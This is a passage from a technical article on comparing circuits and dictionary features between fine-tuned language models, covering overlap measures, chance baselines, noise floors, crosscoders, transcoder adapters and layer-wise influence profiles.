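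Removing the unstable features also had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Many unstable features responded to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

The unstable features didn't match one by one, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE. Two dictionaries can describe the same plane with differently rotated axes, and counting shared features then makes them look different even though the plane is the same. If these results carry over to transcoders, weighting the overlap by influence should make this problem smaller than it is with plain $J$, because the features that fail to match have less influence.

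### When one feature becomes two

Dictionaries can also divide the same information more or less finely. For example, a larger dictionary may replace one general feature with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting.

Suppose A's circuit uses ten features. B's dictionary has six of them and splits each of the other four in two, so that instead of a Texas feature it has one for Texan cities and one for Texan politics. If B's circuit uses all of these, it has 14 features, and

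$$J = \frac{6}{10 + 14 - 6} = \frac{6}{18} \approx 0.33,$$

although the two models represent exactly the same things. If the prompt activates only one half of each pair, B's circuit has ten features and $J$ is 6/14, or 0.43.

This result depends heavily on the matching rule. Suppose the two halves of each split feature are perpendicular and the original direction lies midway between them. Each half then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original. A cut-off of 0.75 rejects every half and leaves $J$ at 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.7 and one partner per feature, one half of each pair matches, so there are ten matches among 14 different features and $J$ is 0.71. If the researcher groups each pair into a supernode, $J$ is 1.

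One way to detect splitting is to check whether a weighted sum of a few of B's decoder vectors reproduces the vector of an unmatched feature in A. Galichin and colleagues used such a fit to compare their features with a known refusal direction. A good fit with two or three related features would suggest that B's dictionary has split the feature. If even many of B's features can't reproduce the vector, the direction is probably missing from B's dictionary, though not necessarily from B itself.

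### Matching features through neurons

Attribution graphs use transcoders, so the stability of transcoder features matters most here. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, some 9,800 (roughly 30%) had a close match in the other transcoder. With a million features, only 22,000 (about 2%) did.

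Of the 9,800 features that reappeared, 7,600 were what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both align with those of a single neuron in the MLP block. They found neuron features in all 13 of the open-source transcoders they examined, which cover models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In the last third of the layers, these features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one. In early layers, they made up no more than a third.

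This suggests a way to match features between two fine-tuned versions of a model, A and B. Each neuron, like each attention head, has an obvious counterpart in the other version. If a feature in A's dictionary and one in B's track the same neuron, the researcher can match them even if their directions differ somewhat. The researcher also needs to record whether each feature tracks the neuron's positive or negative activations, because a neuron can have a separate feature for each. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only base models, and fine-tuning may change what a neuron does.

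Neuron features also show that matching by vectors and matching by activity can give different results. They were typically active about a third as often as the neurons they align with, so a pair could match by vectors but not by activity. Conversely, a feature that tracks a character's position within a line of text had activity that closely followed one neuron's, but its vectors didn't align with that neuron.

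A mismatch among the non-neuron features is harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how closely each transcoder followed its MLP block's response to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone each scored about 0.3, while the non-neuron features scored about 0.05. If A and B differ mainly in their non-neuron features, the difference may come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

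Starting both dictionaries from the same random seed can produce false agreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in a TopK transcoder, features not aligned with neurons still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions. Two dictionaries with the same seed could therefore match partly because both retain part of the same starting directions. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a similar effect influenced an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, because all of its SAEs started from the same seed.

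### A dictionary trained on both models

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once. In the version that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examine in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, each feature $j$ has one activation $f_j(x)$ for both models but a separate decoder vector for each. The reconstructed activations are

$$\tilde h^A(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \tilde h^B(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^B + b^B,$$

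where $b^A$ and $b^B$ are constant vectors. If $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$ have similar lengths, the researcher treats the feature as shared. If $d_j^A$ is close to zero and $d_j^B$ isn't, the feature appears to be specific to B.

Minder and colleagues found that many features that look specific to one model are not. Standard crosscoders use an L1 penalty that grows with the length of the decoder vectors. If a Texas feature is weaker in model A than in model B, the penalty can shrink its vector in A to zero, leaving the missing information in A's reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In a second error, latent decoupling, A also has the information, but the crosscoder uses other features to reconstruct it there. Both errors make a shared feature look specific to B, which lowers the measured overlap.

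To find these errors, they take the feature's vector from B and calculate which multiple of it best reconstructs A's activations. Dividing this by the corresponding multiple for B gives a ratio near 0 if the feature is truly specific to B and near 1 if it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on A's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and repeating it on A's reconstruction detects decoupling. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with an L1 crosscoder and found 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model, but most of these failed the test.

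Minder and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text and puts no direct pressure on the length of the vectors. Most of the chat-specific features in this crosscoder passed the test. To measure how these features affect the output, the researchers took the 3,176 that ranked as most chat-specific, added each half separately to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The more specific half reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's own output by 50% over the first few tokens of a response, and the less specific half reduced it by only 6%.

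Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder still calculates each feature's activation from both models together, so the same features are active for both on any given prompt. The two models can differ only in what those features write. This makes feature drift hard to see, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that activates in new contexts.

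Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that this is likely when fine-tuning covers a narrow subject. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations, and a small, rare change matters little for reconstruction, so common shared features take up most of the available places. This makes the overlap look higher than it is. Their version reserves 80% of the features for differences and adds a training goal that only these features can meet: reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. They tested it on ten narrowly fine-tuned models and found features that could strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. Earlier crosscoders found none with a comparable effect.

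*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) separates the models more strictly by giving each its own set of features that the other can't use. Both designs help find differences, but the researcher decides in advance how many features to reserve for them. The proportion of model-specific features in such a dictionary therefore doesn't measure how much the models share.

### Modelling only what changed

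A transcoder adapter leaves out the shared computation altogether. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, keep the base model's MLP block and train a small transcoder $T$ to supply the difference:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x).$$

A shared transcoder would leave this change in its error nodes. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned to write out long chains of reasoning. As a baseline, they replaced the reasoning model's MLP blocks with the base model's. The hybrid's top next-token prediction differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time. Adding adapters reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active. The adapters also typically recovered 50–90% of the reasoning model's accuracy gains.

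They then built an attribution graph for the word "Wait", which the model wrote after reaching the correct answer to a maths problem, 70. The graph contained adapter features that promote hesitation words, and others that are active on the formatting around the user's question. The number 70 had no meaningful influence, and no adapter feature seemed to check the answer or represent doubt.

To test this account, the researchers identified all 5,623 features for hesitation words or formatting, which made up 2.4% of the total. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and shortened responses by more than half, without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Adding them to the hybrid raised the frequency from near zero to 8.2. Adding only the hesitation features raised it to 1.5, and adding only the formatting features raised it to 0.2, so most of the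 increase required both kinds. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its responses and slightly reduced its accuracy.

The adapter does not include changes to attention heads, and the graph has no nodes for computation that the base model already performed. The hesitation features drew mainly on the base model's representations, so the graph shows what fine-tuning added to the behaviour but not everything that produces it.

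An adapter also can't replace a Jaccard overlap between A and B. Training one adapter for each model, starting from their common base, would produce two separate dictionaries that again need matching. The overlap would also cover only how each model differs from the base. If A and B both still used the base model's route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, but each differed from the base in a few minor, unrelated ways, their adapters could have a $J$ of 0 even though both models reached the answer in the same way. Training a single adapter to turn A into B avoids the matching problem, but all of its features describe differences, so it has no shared features to count.

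## How much overlap should one expect from chance and from measuring one model twice?

Suppose a researcher has matched the features of models A and B as well as possible and finds a $J$ of 0.3. To judge whether this is low, the researcher needs to know how much overlap to expect from chance and from measuring one model twice. Randomly chosen circuits overlap a little, and two circuits extracted from a single unchanged model rarely agree completely, which limits how much agreement to expect between A and B. If chance gives 0.03 and repeated measurement gives 0.9, then 0.3 suggests that the models share something but differ in much else. If repeated measurement gives only 0.35, then 0.3 is hardly evidence of a difference.

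### Random circuits

Take a model with $N$ parts and choose two sets of $k$ parts at random. Each part in the first set has a chance of $k/N$ of also being in the second, so the sets share $k^2/N$ parts on average. The union then has about $2k - k^2/N$ parts, which gives

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N - k}.$$

Only the share $k/N$ matters. Two random circuits that each contain 5% of the parts overlap by 0.05/1.95, or about 0.026.

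| Share of parts in each circuit | $J$ by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.60 |

Circuits as large as those in the last rows occur in practice. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu trained small transformers to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Even their most compact type of circuit contained, on average, 51% to 78% of the available parts, depending on how they trained the model. Two random circuits of these sizes would overlap by 0.35 to 0.63.

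The formula gives an average, and the overlap between small random circuits can be far from it. Sheng and Fu's models have 1,024 attention heads, so the formula gives 0.005 for two random sets of ten heads. Most such pairs share no heads and have a $J$ of 0, but about one in eleven shares at least one. A single shared head gives a $J$ of 1/19, or 0.053, which is about ten times the average. It is therefore safer to simulate thousands of random pairs and report how often they overlap at least as much as the real circuits do.

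It is easy to choose too large an $N$ for features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits of SAE features from Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had 425,984 features in total and the average circuit had 226, so the formula gives a chance overlap of about 0.0003. But only about 10,700 to 31,100 features received a score on any one prompt, because the others had the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts. With a pool of 20,000 features, chance overlap is about 0.006, or twenty times higher. Li and Subramani drew their own random controls only from features that had a score on at least one prompt. A comparison of A and B needs a similar restriction. Otherwise the overlap will look high compared with chance partly because the words of the prompt activate the same features in any version of the model.

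### Why the baseline should match layer, type and score

Important parts also tend to cluster in certain layers, which raises chance overlap. Suppose a model has ten layers with ten heads each, and two circuits contain ten heads each. If the heads could come from any layer, chance overlap would be 0.053. If both circuits use only the last two layers, the pool shrinks to 20 heads and chance overlap rises to 0.33, although the circuits have nothing in common except their depth. A researcher can account for this by drawing random circuits with as many parts in each layer as the real ones. The random circuits can also match the real ones in component type, since a circuit made mostly of MLP blocks draws on a much smaller pool than one made of heads.

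Sheng and Fu's results show how much overlap can depend on the number of candidates. They compared an ordinary, dense model with one in which training had held 75% of the weights at zero. They grouped connections into "edge bundles" by layer, by the types of component at each end, and by whether those components also belonged to the circuits for simpler proofs. They then measured the overlap between the models' ten highest-scoring bundles. For eight-layer models that had only had supervised training, the overlap was 0.14 to 0.15, compared with a random baseline of 0.14 to 0.17. For four-layer models, it was 0.40 to 0.41, compared with a baseline of 0.38 to 0.39. Nearly all of the extra overlap in the four-layer models came from having fewer bundles to choose from.

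Their main comparison used eight-layer models after further training with reinforcement learning, on proofs that both models got right. The edge-bundle overlap was 0.163. When every bundle was equally likely to enter the random sets, those sets overlapped by 0.126 on average and reached 0.163 in only 4% of draws, so a researcher might report a significant similarity. When bundles with higher scores were more likely to enter, the average rose to 0.155, and 32% of draws reached 0.163. The dense model and one with 90% of its weights at zero had almost the same overlap, 0.167, but the score-weighted baseline was only 0.109. Two nearly equal values of $J$ can therefore differ in how far they exceed chance.

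A score-weighted baseline can also be too strict. It uses each model's own scores, so a bundle that scores highly in both models is likely to appear in both random sets. The baseline therefore already includes part of any real agreement, so an overlap that fails to exceed it doesn't show that the models have nothing in common. Sheng and Fu warn that failing to reject such a baseline is not a test of equivalence.

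Sheng and Fu trained the dense and sparse models separately, under different constraints, rather than fine-tuning both from one base model. Low overlap is therefore less surprising there than it would be between A and B, so their results are more useful for understanding measurement than for estimating the effects of fine-tuning.

### How ties can create an overlap

The same dense and sparse models appeared to agree much better on attention heads. Sheng and Fu counted how many of a circuit's connections pass through each head, took the ten heads with the highest counts in each model, and found an overlap of 0.666. Random sets drawn from the 31 heads that appeared in any of these top tens had an overlap of 0.199.

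However, many heads had the same count, and the program filled the ten places by taking tied heads in the order it listed them. This order was the same for both models, so the program favoured the same heads in both. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead, without changing the circuits or the scores, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028. The random baseline hadn't revealed the problem because random draws don't follow the order of the list.

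Breaking ties at random can also mislead. Suppose the same 100 heads tie for first place in both models. Taking the first ten in list order gives a $J$ of 1, while choosing ten at random in each model gives about 1/19, or 0.05. The higher value is closer to the truth because the tied groups are identical. If the groups differ but both include the first ten heads in the list, list order still gives 1, which is too high. A fixed cut-off of ten makes little sense in either case, and including the whole tied group or using a finer score would be better.

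Sheng and Fu used finer scores on a dense and a sparse model trained with another random seed. They adapted EAP-IG to score individual weights and added up the scores for each head, which left no ties at the cut-off. Mean head overlap over nine tasks was 0.0058, compared with a chance level of 0.0053. An overlap of 0.0058 is what one would get if the models shared a single head on one task and none on the other eight. Ranking heads by the measured effect of disabling them gave the same overlap. Setting the highest-ranked weights to zero raised the model's error more than zeroing random weights in 16 of 18 cases, so the weight scores weren't meaningless. The low overlap is therefore more credible than 0.666.

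Ties should be less common in attribution graphs because influence scores are rarely exactly equal. But a researcher who ranks features by the number of prompts on which they appear will get many ties, and should say how they are broken.

### Measuring one model twice

The noise floor is the disagreement between circuits extracted repeatedly from one unchanged model. Gradient-based methods such as EAP-IG involve no random choices, so rerunning them on the same prompts gives the same circuit and a $J$ of 1. To measure the noise floor, the researcher has to vary something that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as the sample of prompts, their wording or a random seed.

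A simple way to vary the sample is to split the prompts in half and extract a circuit from each half. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* does this for models that rate texts, for example for grammar or sentiment. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two rating tasks shared about half or more of their components, and the circuits from two halves of one task agreed at least as well. In two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, the two halves gave mostly the same components but different top edges. The paper suggests that these models have several equivalent routes, so unstable edges may reflect how a model works as well as how noisy the method is. Halving the data also adds noise, so two full-sized samples give a fairer estimate if there are enough prompts.

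The same study also tested the effect of wording by extracting circuits again after paraphrasing the instructions. These circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as the circuits from the two halves of the data overlapped with each other. Renaming the field labels in the prompt lowered the overlap noticeably, even though the task hadn't changed.

When the prompts differ more, lower overlap may reflect something other than noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports mean overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between variants of the same task, far above the chance level of 0.026 for circuits with 5% of the edges but well below 1. One of the tasks lists which object is in which box and then asks for the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and those for the first and eighth positions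 by 0.41. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, so the circuits differ in what they do, even within one model. Including this real difference in the noise floor would hide equally real differences between A and B, so repeated extraction should use prompts of the same kind.

The same study shows that overlap can be only weakly related to function. Across 136 pairs of variants, the median overlap was 0.54 when each circuit also worked on the other variant, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 for the seven pairs in which neither did. The researchers resampled the test prompts to measure how much faithfulness varies by chance, and counted a circuit as failing only if its faithfulness dropped by more than that. A comparison that relies on faithfulness should report this noise floor.

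Seeds matter when extraction involves training. For some of their circuits, Sheng and Fu trained a mask to select which parts to keep. With two seeds on one unchanged model, the edge-bundle overlap was the 0.78 to 0.80 mentioned earlier. That is well above the 0.163 between dense and sparse models, but for the sparse model it is only slightly above chance. Random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, roughly what the chance formula gives for choosing ten bundles out of eleven or twelve. For the dense model, random sets overlapped by about 0.6, so the repeated circuits agreed better than chance.

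Sheng and Fu also compared the order of the bundles using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of each list. It was 0.86 to 0.88 between repeated extractions, compared with about 0.4 for randomly shuffled lists. The extraction was therefore fairly reproducible even in the sparse model, although $J$ alone could hardly show this.

Random seeds affect attribution graphs mainly through the dictionaries. If A and B have separately trained dictionaries, the researcher should also train a second dictionary on A and compare A's circuits under the two. These circuits may overlap more than whole dictionaries do, for which Paulo and Belrose's results imply a $J$ of 0.27, because the features that reappear tend to matter more. Without this control, however, a similar $J$ between A and B could come entirely from the dictionaries.

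### When the attribution method changes

Changing the attribution method can have an even larger effect, as in *Judge Circuits*, where edge overlaps between methods were 0.31 and 0.03. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which uses the same activation differences but changes how the gradient passes back through the model. On average over five models and six tasks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. With EAP-IG alone, component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

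Disagreement between methods doesn't belong in the noise floor if A and B were compared with a single method, because the method can't be the source of the difference. But a low $J$ then shows only that A and B differ in the features this method selects. Another method might select features on which they agree, and repeating the whole comparison with a second method is a good way to check.

### Putting the two reference values together

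Once a researcher has both values, one way to place the observed overlap between them is

$$\frac{J_{AB} - J_{\text{chance}}}{J_{\text{repeat}} - J_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $J_{\text{repeat}}$ is the overlap between repeated extractions. The result is 0 if A and B agree no better than chance and 1 if they agree as well as one model agrees with itself. With an observed $J$ of 0.3 and a chance level of 0.03, it is 0.35 if repeated extraction gives 0.8, and 0.73 if it gives 0.4. It becomes useless when the two reference values are close. For Sheng and Fu's sparse model they differ by only about 0.03, so a tiny change in $J_{AB}$ could move the result from 0 to 1. The researcher should also measure $J_{\text{repeat}}$ in both models, because fine-tuning may have made one of them harder to measure.

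Another control is to repeat the training with a different seed. Sheng and Fu did this for models of the same sparsity and found an edge-bundle overlap of 0.36 for dense models and 0.55 for models with 75% of weights at zero. Both are well below the 0.78 to 0.80 from repeated extraction, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the extraction code and the set of tasks differed. For A and B, this control would mean fine-tuning the base model twice on A's data, changing only the seed. If the two copies of A overlap no more than A and B do, we can learn little from the low overlap between A and B about the difference in their training data or methods.

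### Components, neurons and features

The size of the units affects both reference values. Li and Subramani tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that ranged from adding two-digit numbers to answering school science questions. They built circuits first from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and then from individual MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept on at least half the prompts.

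In the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, component circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for evaluating logical expressions and for picking the right name in a short narrative were identical. A chance baseline that matches component type accounts for most of the overlap in Gemma. Each circuit has about 24 of the model's 234 components, so the simple chance formula gives an overlap of only 0.05. But the circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, and the model has just 26 of these. Two random sets of 24 MLP blocks would overlap by about 24/28, or 0.86. If each circuit instead has 22 random MLP blocks and two random heads, the expected overlap is still about 0.63.

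Chance doesn't account for all of the overlap in the other models. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks, and by a similar calculation, circuits with its usual mix of heads and MLP blocks would overlap by roughly 0.15 by chance. The average overlap between tasks was at least 0.36 in every model. In Llama, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three are heads, one of which puts most of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

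To test whether the shared components are specific to a task, Li and Subramani disabled each task's circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on every task. With EAP-IG, disabling a task's own component circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling another task's circuit. The components matter for nearly every task, so high overlap between coarse units is weak evidence of a common mechanism. Models A and B could both rely on the same MLP blocks for Dallas even if one identifies Texas as an intermediate step and the other goes directly from Dallas to Austin. A useful control is to compare A's circuit for capitals with its circuit for an unrelated task, such as addition. If those two circuits overlap as much as A's and B's circuits for capitals do, the overlap between the models is not evidence that they share a mechanism specific to capitals.

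The results for neuron circuits were almost the opposite. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56. Disabling a task's own neurons lowered performance by 29.4 points more than disabling another task's neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, an average neuron circuit had about 2,200 of 239,616 neurons, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.005. An overlap of 0.4 between neuron circuits can therefore be stronger evidence of shared computation than an overlap of 0.8 between component circuits.

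However, neurons vary much more from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected on a single prompt, but only 3.9% of the neurons. SAE features, which Li and Subramani tested only in Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like neurons: the task circuit covered 17.3% of the features selected on a prompt, compared with 9.4% of the neurons in the same model. Using the same prompts for A and B therefore matters even more with features than with components. The noise floor also has to be measured on features, because one measured on components would greatly overstate the overlap to expect from measuring one model twice.

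## What does the distribution of influence over layers add?

Feature overlap does not show which layers of the two models contain the unshared features. They could be spread evenly or all be in the few layers where model A works out that Dallas is in Texas. Researchers therefore also compare layer profiles, which record the share of total influence in each layer, or calculate the overlap separately for early, middle and late layers.

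Profiles can be compared without matching features between dictionaries, because layer 12 in A always corresponds to layer 12 in B. If B's dictionary splits A's Texas feature in two, $J$ falls, but the profile stays about the same as long as both halves are in the original layer.

### Profiles, centroids and distances

If $I_i$ is the influence of node $i$, the share of layer $\ell$ is

$$a_\ell = \frac{\sum_{i \in \ell} |I_i|}{\sum_i |I_i|}.$$

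The absolute values matter for methods such as EAP-IG, whose scores can be negative, because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel within a layer. The researcher also has to decide which layer an edge belongs to. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* uses the layer where the edge starts, while Kong and colleagues count each edge in both the layer where it starts and the layer where it ends. An edge from layer 2 to layer 20 therefore makes influence appear in earlier layers under the first method than under the second.

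The centroid summarises a profile in one number, the average depth of the influence. If relative depth $r_\ell$ runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, the centroid is $c = \sum_\ell a_\ell r_\ell$. Suppose A and B each have four layers and the following profiles.

| Relative depth | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.633 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.633 |

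The centroids are equal, although B makes no use of the second layer and relies much more on the first and last. Total variation detects the difference:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\ell |a_\ell^A - a_\ell^B| = 0.4.$$

This means that 40% of the influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other. The earth mover's distance also depends on how far it moves. Here 0.2 moves from the second layer to the first and 0.2 from the third to the fourth. Each move covers a third of the model's depth, so the distance is 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.13. The centroid stays the same because the two moves are equal and opposite. A large shift in the profile can therefore leave the centroid unchanged, although any change in the centroid does mean that the profile has changed.

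Total variation ignores how far influence moves between layers. In a 28-layer model, moving all the influence from one layer to the next gives a total variation of 1, but an earth mover's distance of 1/27, or about 0.04.

Comparisons of profiles also need a noise floor. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used total variation to compare how attribution was distributed over token positions, rather than layers, in pairs of circuits. For Pythia-1.4B, the average was 0.032 when both circuits came from the same group of inputs and 0.047 when they came from different groups. The difference between these averages was statistically significant, but most of the 0.047 was also present between circuits from the same group.

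A profile also limits how high the weighted overlap can be. If $\mathrm{TV}_f$ is the total variation between the two models' shares of influence for individual features, $J_w$ equals $(1 - \mathrm{TV}_f)/(1 + \mathrm{TV}_f)$. Adding up the features in each layer can only reduce the total variation, so

$$J_w \le \frac{1 - \mathrm{TV}}{1 + \mathrm{TV}}.$$

If two models' distributions of influence over layers differ by a total variation distance of 0.4, $J_w$ can't exceed 0.43, however well the features match, although plain $J$ could still be 1. Identical distributions are compatible with any overlap from 0 to 1.

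### Reading the overlap and the profile together

If the overlap is high and the profiles are similar, A and B probably use many of the same features to a similar degree. They could still connect these features differently, and the comparison would miss changes in attention patterns.

High overlap with different profiles suggests that the models weight the same features differently. For example, B might rely more than A on the direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. This would change the profile but leave $J$ high if the shortcut and the route through Texas depend on features at different depths.

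When the overlap is low and the profiles differ, the computation may have moved to other layers. B might identify Texas several layers earlier than A does, or it might have dropped that step. The low overlap adds little evidence here because features in different layers usually can't match.

Low feature overlap with similar layer profiles is the hardest result to interpret. The two dictionaries may represent the same features differently. B may also use other Texas features in the same layers, which is reorganisation within layers. Or B may link Dallas directly to Austin at the depth where A identifies the state. A profile can't distinguish these cases because it measures how much influence each layer has, not what it computes.

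### From autoregressive models to diffusion models

Kong and colleagues combined edge overlap with a centroid, measured in layers, which they call the centre of gravity. They studied two autoregressive models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, which write text from left to right and can attend only to earlier tokens. Further training had turned these into the masked diffusion models Dream and DiffuLLaMA, respectively, which fill in hidden tokens over one or more steps and can attend to the text on both sides.

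Two of the four tasks, picking the right name in a short narrative and giving a year later than one in the prompt, require only the text before the answer. The other two, filling in a missing phrase and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, depend on the whole sequence. To check this grouping, the researchers measured whether including the later text reduced Dream's uncertainty about a token. They found the same grouping with a second diffusion model, LLaDA.

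They scored edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 1,000 in each model.

| Task | Models | Edge overlap | Centre before | Centre after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen to Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Years | Qwen to Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Years | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen to Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
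| Countdown | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | Qwen to Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Missing phrase | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues infer, as a working explanation, that diffusion training keeps inherited computation when it still suits the task and moves computation to earlier layers when the answer depends on the whole sequence.

The overlap alone wouldn't have shown this pattern. Between Qwen and Dream, the overlap was slightly higher for missing phrases than for names, yet the centre moved by about ten layers for phrases and only three for names. The centre was also more stable when the researchers used a harder corrupted prompt for the name task. Both models' centres moved by only 1.3 layers, while the overlap doubled from 0.193 to 0.390.

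However, the size of the shift for missing phrases is doubtful. The main result for Dream used three diffusion steps and put the centre at layer 3.8. In a separate test, the centre was at layer 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four, so the shift from Qwen was about three layers instead of ten. The shift was in the same direction in both tests, but the paper doesn't explain why its size differed.

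The near-zero overlap on Countdown is also hard to reconcile with the paper's lists of top edges. An overlap of 0.008 means that Qwen and Dream share about 16 of their 1,000 edges. Yet the two models' lists share 12 of 30 edges, an overlap of 0.25. If the lists come from the same ranking, the top 50 edges must overlap by at least 0.14, but the reported range for 50 to 1,000 edges is 0.008 to 0.041. The results for LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA on names conflict in a similar way, as their lists share 20 of 30 edges.

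The lists also show the weakness of a centroid. Dream's centre for Countdown is at layer 4.8, but its 30 top edges all connect components in layers 0 and 1 or in layers 21 to 27. A profile with about 80% of its influence in layer 0 and the rest in layer 25 would have nearly the same centre.

Kong and colleagues tested some of these edges and components by disabling them. On the name task, disabling the edges that the two models shared cut accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling as many randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4%. The shared edges mattered far more than an overlap of 0.193 might suggest. On Countdown, disabling selected components in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model cut accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while disabling control components left it at 89.4%. This supports the claim that the early components matter, but the paper reports no matching test on the autoregressive model,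 so these components may have been just as necessary before the diffusion training.

These models also differ more than A and B would after ordinary fine-tuning. Diffusion training changes the training objective, the direction of attention and the way the model produces an answer, and it uses new data. Kong and colleagues say they can't separate these causes. We therefore shouldn't expect a shift of ten layers when two versions still predict the next token.

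### Overlap in early, middle and late layers

Suppose the graphs of A and B each contain 100 features, with 50 in early layers, 30 in middle layers and 20 in late layers. The models share 40, 3 and 12 of these, respectively. The overlap is then 0.67 in the early layers, 0.05 in the middle and 0.43 in the late layers. The overall $J$ of 0.38 doesn't show that the middle layers have almost nothing in common. If A identifies Texas in the middle layers, those are the layers to test next.

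Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, calculated overlap this way, but between prompts in one model, Gemma-2-2B. Their prompts require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. The overlaps below are averages over pairs of prompts about different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland.

| Question | Early | Middle | Late |
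|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Author of a character's book | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| Founder of a product's company | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

Early layers mostly handle what the prompts have in common, while late layers produce answers that differ. A and B would receive the same prompt and give the same answer, so their overlap could be much higher in both early and late layers. The results are more useful as a warning that a high overall $J$ may come largely from early features that respond to the prompt's wording.

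Birardi and Paulo also checked whether shared features had the same role. Their method, probe prompting, runs a graph's features on four or five related prompts, then uses fixed rules to group features that respond to the same concept or promote the same word. Of the 148 features shared by the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 119 had the same label in both and carried about half of the influence. Another 15 had the label "say Austin" in one graph and "say Sacramento" in the other. Matching by feature number counts these 15 as shared even though they seem to support different answers.

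Weighting by influence sharpened the contrast between layers. For state capitals, features with the same label in both graphs carried an average of 74.6% of the influence in layers 0 to 5, but only 16.3% from layer 16 onwards.

### What can distort a profile

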